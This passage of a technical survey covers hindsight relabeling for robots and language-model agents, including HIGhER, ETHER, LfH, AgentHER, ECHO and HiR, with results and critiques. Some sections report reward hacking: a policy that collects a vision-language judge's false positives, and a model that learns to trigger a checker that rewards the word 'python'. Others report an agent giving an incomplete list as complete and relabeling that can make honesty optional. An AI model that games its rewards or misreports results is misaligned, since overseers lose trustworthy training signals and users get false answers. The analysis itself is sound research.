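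Some instructions are hard to infer from a single state. Cideron and colleagues say that their mapper can't produce negative instructions, such as "Do not pick the red ball", or alternatives, such as "Pick the red ball or the blue key". If an agent is holding a green key, that state doesn't show that the instruction was to avoid a red ball. They suggest showing the mapper several successes at the same instruction at once, which might reveal what the successes have in common. Chan and colleagues' scripted teacher could handle "or" and "avoid" because a programmer had written rules for them.

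Finally, the mapper trains only on final states, so its sentences for states in the middle of an episode are unreliable. HIGhER therefore uses the *final* strategy, although *future* did better in the 2017 experiments. This does little harm in the grid world, where the agent achieves nothing until it picks up an object, which ends the episode. It would do more harm on Jiang and colleagues' table, where the agent completes many instructions in one episode.

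### Later attempts

Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm that must touch one of two objects. Their mapper takes as input the sequence of states up to the moment of contact, not just the last one. The algorithm gives relabeled steps a success reward or a slightly reduced penalty without testing the new sentence. The environment still has to signal when the arm has touched the wrong object, so it determines which moments are worth describing.

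On the hardest version, with nine colours, three shapes and 81 instructions, the agent with the learned mapper reached a success rate of about 65%. It reached 40% without relabeling, and only 30% with a scripted teacher that was always right. This is surprising, since the learned mapper was only 70–85% accurate. Röder and colleagues suggest that its errors make the policy more robust, or that its more varied sentences reduce the bias from choosing goals in hindsight, but they didn't test either explanation separately. Since the scripted teacher did worse than no relabeling, something about their way of relabeling may have hurt performance on this task. The learned mapper also brought little benefit on the easiest version, and on the one with nine colours but a single shape, plain training overtook both kinds of relabeling. Lucky successes are common with only two objects, so these experiments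 don't address the objection about rare successes.

Denamganaï and colleagues try to learn both the mapper m and the test f. This is risky because the two functions can agree with each other and still be useless. The test could accept every sentence, or the mapper could return "pick up the grey box" for every state, an extreme case of systematic error.

ETHER trains two networks on a guessing game. A speaker describes an observation in invented words, and a listener must pick it out from a set that includes 64 others, or signal that it isn't there. The speaker then acts as the mapping and the listener as the success test. Both train on states from whole episodes, so ETHER can use the *future* strategy and doesn't need to wait for successes. To connect the invented words with the real instructions, ETHER links each word in an instruction to what the agent observes during the episode.

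Denamganaï and colleagues prove that perfect play rules out both useless solutions, because the speaker must give every observation its own description and the listener must reject some pairs. The proof rules out sentences that are too vague but not ones that are too specific. A mapping that gives every state a different sentence is equivalent to using whole states as goals, so it loses the main advantage of language, that one sentence covers many states.

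In practice, the invented language matched the real one poorly. The speaker used the right word for some visible colour in 25% of observations and for some visible shape in 16%, and it never managed to name both the colour and the shape of the same object. The agents nevertheless differed in success rate after a million observations:

| Agent | Success rate (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No relabeling | 58 | 4 |
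| ETHER | 68 | 5 |
| Perfect teacher that describes only pickups | 74 | 7 |
| Perfect teacher that also describes the surroundings | 62 | 4 |

ETHER's lead over no relabeling is about 10 points, with a standard error of roughly 6, so the lead is suggestive but could be chance. When the agent had picked nothing up, the teacher in the last row gave it true sentences such as "wall in front, blue box on the right". The agent seems to have done worse with this teacher than with the one that described only pickups, though the uncertainty is similar. In Chan and colleagues' grid world, descriptions of unwanted outcomes helped. A likely reason for the difference is that reaching red lava takes the same skill as reaching a red goal, whereas facing a wall teaches the agent little about picking things up.

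All the learned mappers in these experiments started with no knowledge of language and learned a small artificial vocabulary inside one simulator. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues had already suggested replacing their scripted functions with models trained elsewhere, using an image-captioning model for Ω and a question-answering model for Ψ.

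## Letting a pretrained model say what was achieved

Jiang and colleagues' idea of using an existing captioning model became practical once companies had trained vision-language models on images and text from across the internet. Such a model can recognise a banana before the agent has lifted one, so unlike HIGhER's mapper, it doesn't need the agent to succeed by chance first. Since 2023, researchers have used pretrained models as the achieved-goal mapping m, the success test f, or both.

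### An early case: "What is this object?"

*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) states the idea in the 2017 notation. The mapping takes the camera image O(s) instead of the state s and returns a sentence. The condition becomes f_{m(O(s))}(s) = 1, so the state that produced the image must satisfy the sentence.

Their agent moves around a simulated house full of everyday objects. It had learned to lift things by imitating recordings of people, from which the researchers had removed every episode that mentioned any of ten test objects. It could therefore lift a plane without knowing the word "plane". The method had four steps:

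1. Tell the agent to "lift an object" in about 10,000 episodes.
2. Give the last image of each episode to Flamingo, a vision-language model, with the question "What is this object?"
3. Put "Lift a" in front of the answer.
4. Train the agent to imitate each episode, with the new sentence as its instruction.

When told to lift one particular object of the ten, the agent succeeded 7% of the time before this training and 64% after. With true labels from the simulator, it reached 98%. The method has no success test, because imitation treats every label as true.

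The question in the prompt determines what kind of goal the agent learns. In a room with five objects in five colours, the agent learned to fetch things by colour when the question was "What color is this object?", with 81% success. Flamingo could turn even an arbitrary set of preferences into a goal when given examples of what an imaginary John Doe likes, though success was then only 64%, compared with 50% by chance.

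When asked whether an item was food or a toy, Flamingo often called the simulated food a toy, because the graphics made it look like toy food. The agent's success rate on this task rose from 61% to 83% when the prompt included example images of two foods and two toys.

Adding examples to the prompt did not always help. In the ten-object task, 32 examples raised the share of labels with the right name from 55% to 77%, but the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 53%. Without examples, Flamingo's wrong answers usually contained none of the ten names, so they did little harm. With examples, it nearly always gave one of the ten names, often that of an object in the background. Random mistakes did little damage in HIGhER's noise test, but Flamingo's mistakes depended on what was in the picture. Discarding the half of the labels with the lowest confidence raised the success rate to 79%. Sumers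 and colleagues conclude that *precision*, the share of task-relevant labels that are right, matters much more than the share of all labels that are right.

### Learning from Hindsight

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use a pretrained model for both functions and train by reinforcement instead of imitation. Their agent is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes several attempts at the same instruction and compares their rewards. Attempt i gets an *advantage* of

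Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

Learning from Hindsight (LfH) returns to any group of eight attempts whose mean reward is below 0.8:

1. It picks one failed attempt at random and gives the video to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, along with the original instruction and a list of the objects in the scene.
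2. The model decides whether the gripper touched an object. If not, it answers "Nothing", and LfH discards the relabel.
3. Otherwise, the model writes one instruction of under 20 words that describes what the robot did.
4. In separate queries, the same model receives the video of each attempt and judges whether the robot completed the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
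5. GRPO trains on the original group and the relabeled one together.

Suppose the instruction is "put the green container in the bowl" and all eight attempts fail, but two of them put a roll of tape in the bowl. Under the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", those two attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are +1.7 for the two successes and −0.6 for the six failures, and the agent can now learn from the attempts.

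An attempt that the model labels "unsure" can get as much credit as a definite success, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the model answers "unsure" for one attempt and "no" for the other seven, the "unsure" attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a "yes" would get in its place. The 0.5 for "unsure" works as a middle grade only if the group contains both a "yes" and a "no".

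GRPO is on-policy, so combining it with relabeling raises the open problem that Plappert and colleagues listed. An exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², and training with the exact correction did worse than plain GRPO. LfH uses only the ratio for the current step, which has a median of 0.94. This keeps training stable but adds a bias, because it ignores how the new instruction would have changed the earlier steps.

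Xu and colleagues tested LfH on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which pairs familiar scenes with new instructions. After 6 training steps, LfH matched the level GRPO reached after about 30, so it needed about a fifth as many attempts. It could train on 70–80% of the groups, compared with 20–40% for GRPO. This saves robot time but not computing, since relabeling took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 graphics processors.

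The gains depend on the labels matching the behaviour. At first the robot never succeeded at "close the microwave", and training with GRPO alone left its success rate at zero. With LfH, which relabeled failures with instructions such as "put the mug inside the microwave", the policy eventually succeeded 94% of the time. Shuffling the new instructions among the groups, with everything else unchanged, reduced success to 0%. In the main tests, random rewards, paraphrases of the original instruction and rescoring under the original instruction each helped only a little.

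They also removed parts of the prompts on one of the four sets of tasks, and each removal reduced the gains. Without the "Nothing" option, the model wrongly labeled videos of an idle robot as successes. Without "unsure", it had to give a definite answer on ambiguous videos. Without the object list, its labels were less consistent and less tied to the scene.

The last test used a real Franka robot arm with a policy trained on 20 demonstrations of each of nine other tasks. This starting policy never succeeded at the new task, putting the green container in the bowl, because it often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 attempts, LfH reached a 56% success rate and GRPO reached 22%. The difference is large, but each figure comes from a single training run.

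A person judged whether the robot had completed the commanded task, and Qwen3-VL judged only the relabeled tasks. As in the example of the tray with a switch, only the commanded goal had a trustworthy signal, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot can learn without any trusted success test. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that when a vision-language model supplied all the rewards, a policy learned to collect false positives on a nut-assembly task and never completed it.

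LfH's prompts focus on where objects end up. In navigation, where a robot follows directions through a building, the route matters too. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) has a model write a new instruction for the whole path and then checks that its meaning fits. Such goals don't have to be decidable from a single state.

### AgentHER and the two judges

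Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies relabeling to language-model agents that browse websites and call software tools. Ding defines a new request as a *valid hindsight goal* for a recorded episode if it meets two conditions:

- The observations in the episode support every factual claim that the request implies.
- Two independent language models each have a confidence of at least θ that the episode is a successful demonstration of the request.

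The 2017 condition on m refers to a success test that exists independently of relabeling. Ding's second condition instead defines "valid" partly by the judges' opinion. Ding's first condition could still exclude a request that both judges wrongly accept, but the method can check that condition only with language models.

One model discards episodes with crashes or serious reasoning errors and summarises what the agent found out. GPT-4o mini then writes a request that the episode would fulfil perfectly, and rates its own confidence. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company, compares the request with the full record. The steps in the episode stay the same. The agent then learns to imitate the relabeled episodes, and a preference objective teaches it that each episode suits the new request better than the original one.

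Ding trained four models and tested them on web tasks (WebArena) and tool-use tasks (ToolBench). Their success rates were 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points higher than when trained only on successes. For example, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.8% to 26.5% on WebArena. With random requests in place of the hindsight goals, it still reached 20.4%, so 2.6 of those 8.7 points don't depend on the labels being right. The preference objective may account for those 2.6 points.

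To measure label noise, three people rated samples of the accepted requests without knowing the judges' scores. About 10 of 169 requests (5.9%) were invalid with one judge and about 4 of 137 (2.9%) with two, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the confidence threshold had a larger effect, raising the share of invalid requests to 15% and lowering the success rate by 4.2 points.

Even if no request passes both judges, the algorithm can still accept one based on the first model's confidence alone, as long as it is at least 0.8θ. The best value of θ in the experiments was 0.5, so a confidence of 0.4 is enough.

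One of the paper's examples is a label that both judges should have rejected. The agent had to list the user's open GitLab issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, and a filter for recent updates returned 8, so the other three must have been older. But the agent reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". AgentHER treated this as a search with no possible matches and changed the request to "List all open issues assigned to me", with their labels and dates. The judges accepted the new request with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because all 11 issues had appeared in the record. However, the agent's final answer still mentions only 8, so an agent that imitates this episode practises giving an incomplete list when asked for all open issues.

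A stronger check is to run the agent again on the new task. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani et al., 2025) does this and reports that roughly half of the failed episodes turn into passes. The method then no longer relies only on a judge's reading of the first run. A failed second run doesn't prove that the label was wrong, though, since the agent may have done worse the second time.

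### Rewriting the steps as well

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) changes the steps as well as the goal. Its method, ECHO, uses a language model to summarise an episode, list other goals the agent could have reached, and write a short plan for each. The agent keeps these plans as notes for later episodes, and the network's weights don't change. ECHO keeps the shorter plan when there are two for the same goal.

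In one episode, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star. ECHO wrote a plan for picking up the star. HER could not have used the star as a hindsight goal, because the agent never picked it up.

The drawback of this flexibility is that ECHO's plan is a prediction rather than a record of what the actions did. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of these plans to follow, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps in the plan, and in the other four the agent did not follow its instructions.

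In a grid world with four rooms, ECHO earned an average reward 80% higher than the same agent without notes and 42% higher than the next best method. The layout did not change between episodes, so remembered locations stayed correct. In a simulated company where the agent had to ask colleagues for information, ECHO also beat the agent without notes, but it was less accurate than Reflexion, a simpler method in which the model writes itself general advice.

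### Deleting the conditions that an answer broke

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies hindsight relabeling to the written answers of language models. Each instruction consists of a task and a list of constraints, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. A program checks constraints such as word limits, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judges matters such as style. The method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), takes a failed answer, deletes the constraints it broke from the instruction, and gives the same answer a reward of 1 for the shortened instruction.

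If the checks are right, this mapping always meets the 2017 condition. It can also produce a goal as empty as "any state". When an answer breaks every constraint, only the bare task remains, and the reward formula returns 1 for any text. HiR makes this less likely by increasingly favouring answers that meet more of the constraints during training.

HiR also keeps the original instruction. For each instruction the model writes six answers, and all six stay in the training data with the rewards they earned. HiR then adds copies of two failed answers with shortened instructions, so the same text earns 0 under the full instruction and 1 under the shortened one. The printed objective averages the two groups separately, which gives the two copies as much total weight as the six originals. Zhang and colleagues show that, with some simplifications, the model learns to prefer good answers over bad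 ones and to prefer the shortened instruction over the full one as a match for a given answer. They argue that this contrast helps the model identify which constraint it missed.

The contrast has a different effect if the deleted constraint concerns honesty or safety. Suppose a company asks for a description of a herbal tea with three conditions:

- at most 50 words;
- bullet points;
- no health claims that the data sheet doesn't support.

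The model writes 40 words in bullet points and includes the claim that the tea cures insomnia, which is not in the data sheet. This text earns 0 under the original instruction and 1 after HiR deletes the third condition. If the model had left out the bullet points instead, the relabel would teach it something true, since few people mind a description without bullet points unless they asked for them. But people expect a product description to be honest even when they don't ask for honesty, and this relabel teaches the model that a false claim is fine unless the instruction forbids it.

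A reward that checks only the stated constraints would give this text a 1 for the shorter request even without relabeling, but relabeling also determines which answers are paired with which requests in training. Suppose that 100 answers fail, 40 because they are too long and 60 because they contain a false claim. If HiR replayed them all, it would keep the honesty condition for the 40 and delete it for the 60. The answers paired with the condition would then all be honest, while those paired with the shorter request would all contain a false claim. In ordinary training on the shorter request, honest and dishonest answers would earn the same reward, so training would favor neither. Plappert and colleagues' example of an action with a random result shows the same selection problem.

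How much this matters in practice is unknown. The original copies still penalise the false claim under the full instruction, and that penalty may carry over to requests that don't mention honesty. Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks mostly cover matters such as format, length, style and content, and none is designed to measure whether a model stays honest or safe when nobody asks it to. A simple remedy would be a hand-written list of conditions that HiR may never delete, with no replay for answers that break them.

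HiR works well for ordinary constraints. The researchers trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 instructions, which averaged seven constraints each. They tested each model on seven benchmarks, and HiR beat every other training method in 20 of the 21 cases. Its lead over the best alternative averaged 2.8 points. Choosing which failures to replay, instead of picking them at random, added about 1.3 points.

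DeepSeek-V3.1 was the judge in both training and testing, so the models could have overfit to that judge. This can't explain all of the gains, because HiR's lead was larger on the three benchmarks that use only program-checkable constraints (3.9 points) than on the other four (2.0).

### What people still write by hand

None of these methods needs a formula for m, but people still make many decisions by hand about what counts as a goal when they write the prompts and choose the settings.

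| Choice | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Sumers and colleagues ask for a name, a colour or a category | The labels leave out the object's other features |
| Object names | Xu and colleagues tell the model to shorten "akita_black_bowl_1" to "bowl" | A black bowl and a white one can give the same goal |
| Rejection rule | LfH keeps an episode only if the gripper touched something | Pointing at an object, or staying clear of it, never becomes a goal |
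| Evidence | LfH's judge decides from the last frame | The manner and order of the actions don't count |
| Allowed goals | In the grid world, Hu and colleagues allow only picking up an object | Opening a door never becomes a goal |
| Threshold | Ding requires a confidence of 0.5 | Some wrong labels get in, and some right ones stay out |
| Deletable conditions | Zhang and colleagues let HiR delete any constraint | Honesty can become optional |

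Designers made some of these same decisions with formulas. For example, LfH's prompt allows the robot to still be touching an object that has reached its target, as did Kilinc and colleagues' stacking test.

The argument about indifference also applies here, with the relabeler's sentence replacing m(s) and the judge's verdict replacing f. LfH's judge checks only the requirements in the instruction, so a bowl that lands upside down passes "put the bowl on the plate". Qwen3-VL could write "put the bowl upside down on the plate", which a mapping that returns only positions can't express. But the prompt specifies short instructions and doesn't mention which way up an object is.

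Even so, the designer has much less work to do. Xu and colleagues used two prompts for all their tasks, whereas Matthews and colleagues needed 512 success tests for a single game. A goal like "put the mug inside the microwave" no longer needs code that detects when one object is inside another. Designers can also easily change what they ask the model, as Sumers and colleagues did when they asked about names and colours for the same episodes.

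### Errors that nobody can read

Anyone who reads m(s) = s_object can see that it leaves out rotation and can work out exactly which states it fails to distinguish. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so people have to look for its errors by checking samples of its output, and a sample reveals little about kinds of cases it doesn't contain. A formula also always maps a given state to the same achieved goal, while a model's answer can change with the camera angle, the wording of the prompt or the version of the model.

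Xu and colleagues show an episode whose original instruction was "put the wine bottle in the bowl". Qwen3-VL relabeled it as "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl", although the simulated bottle presumably has no contents. They acknowledge that such hallucinations remain possible. The second query is meant to catch bad labels, but it goes to the same model, which may misread the video the same way again.

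Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty reward checkers for language models and conclude that whether such errors ruin training depends more on their pattern than on their rate. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test only from 76% to 72%. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 86% to 0.6%. The second error was more harmful because the model could learn to trigger it, which isn't possible when errors are random.

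This danger is smaller for LfH than for a system that relies on a model for every reward, because the commanded task keeps its trusted success test. AgentHER has no such protection during relabeling. Using models from two companies should help, but different models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges give only about as much information as two independent votes.

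A judge's errors can also spread from a few examples to a whole category. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", often with another model as the judge. Among the 750 training questions, one model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, but the judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 98% of held-out questions about former capitals that it could otherwise name, but it still named present-day capitals. Its overall accuracy and rate of saying "I don't know" did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

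The threshold caused part of the problem. The judge gave a 96% probability that Rome was the right answer for the Roman Republic, but the researchers had set a strict threshold and accepted only answers above 98%. Designers can't tell from a number like this which categories it will exclude.

These experiments didn't involve relabeling, but a relabeler could cause a similar loss. Suppose LfH's model often fails to detect when the gripper touches glass. It would answer "Nothing" for most of those episodes, and the robot would have few relabeled episodes with glass objects to learn from. If few of the test tasks involved glass, the average success rate would barely change. Finding the gap would require measuring success on glass objects separately, which someone would do only if they already suspected a problem with glass.
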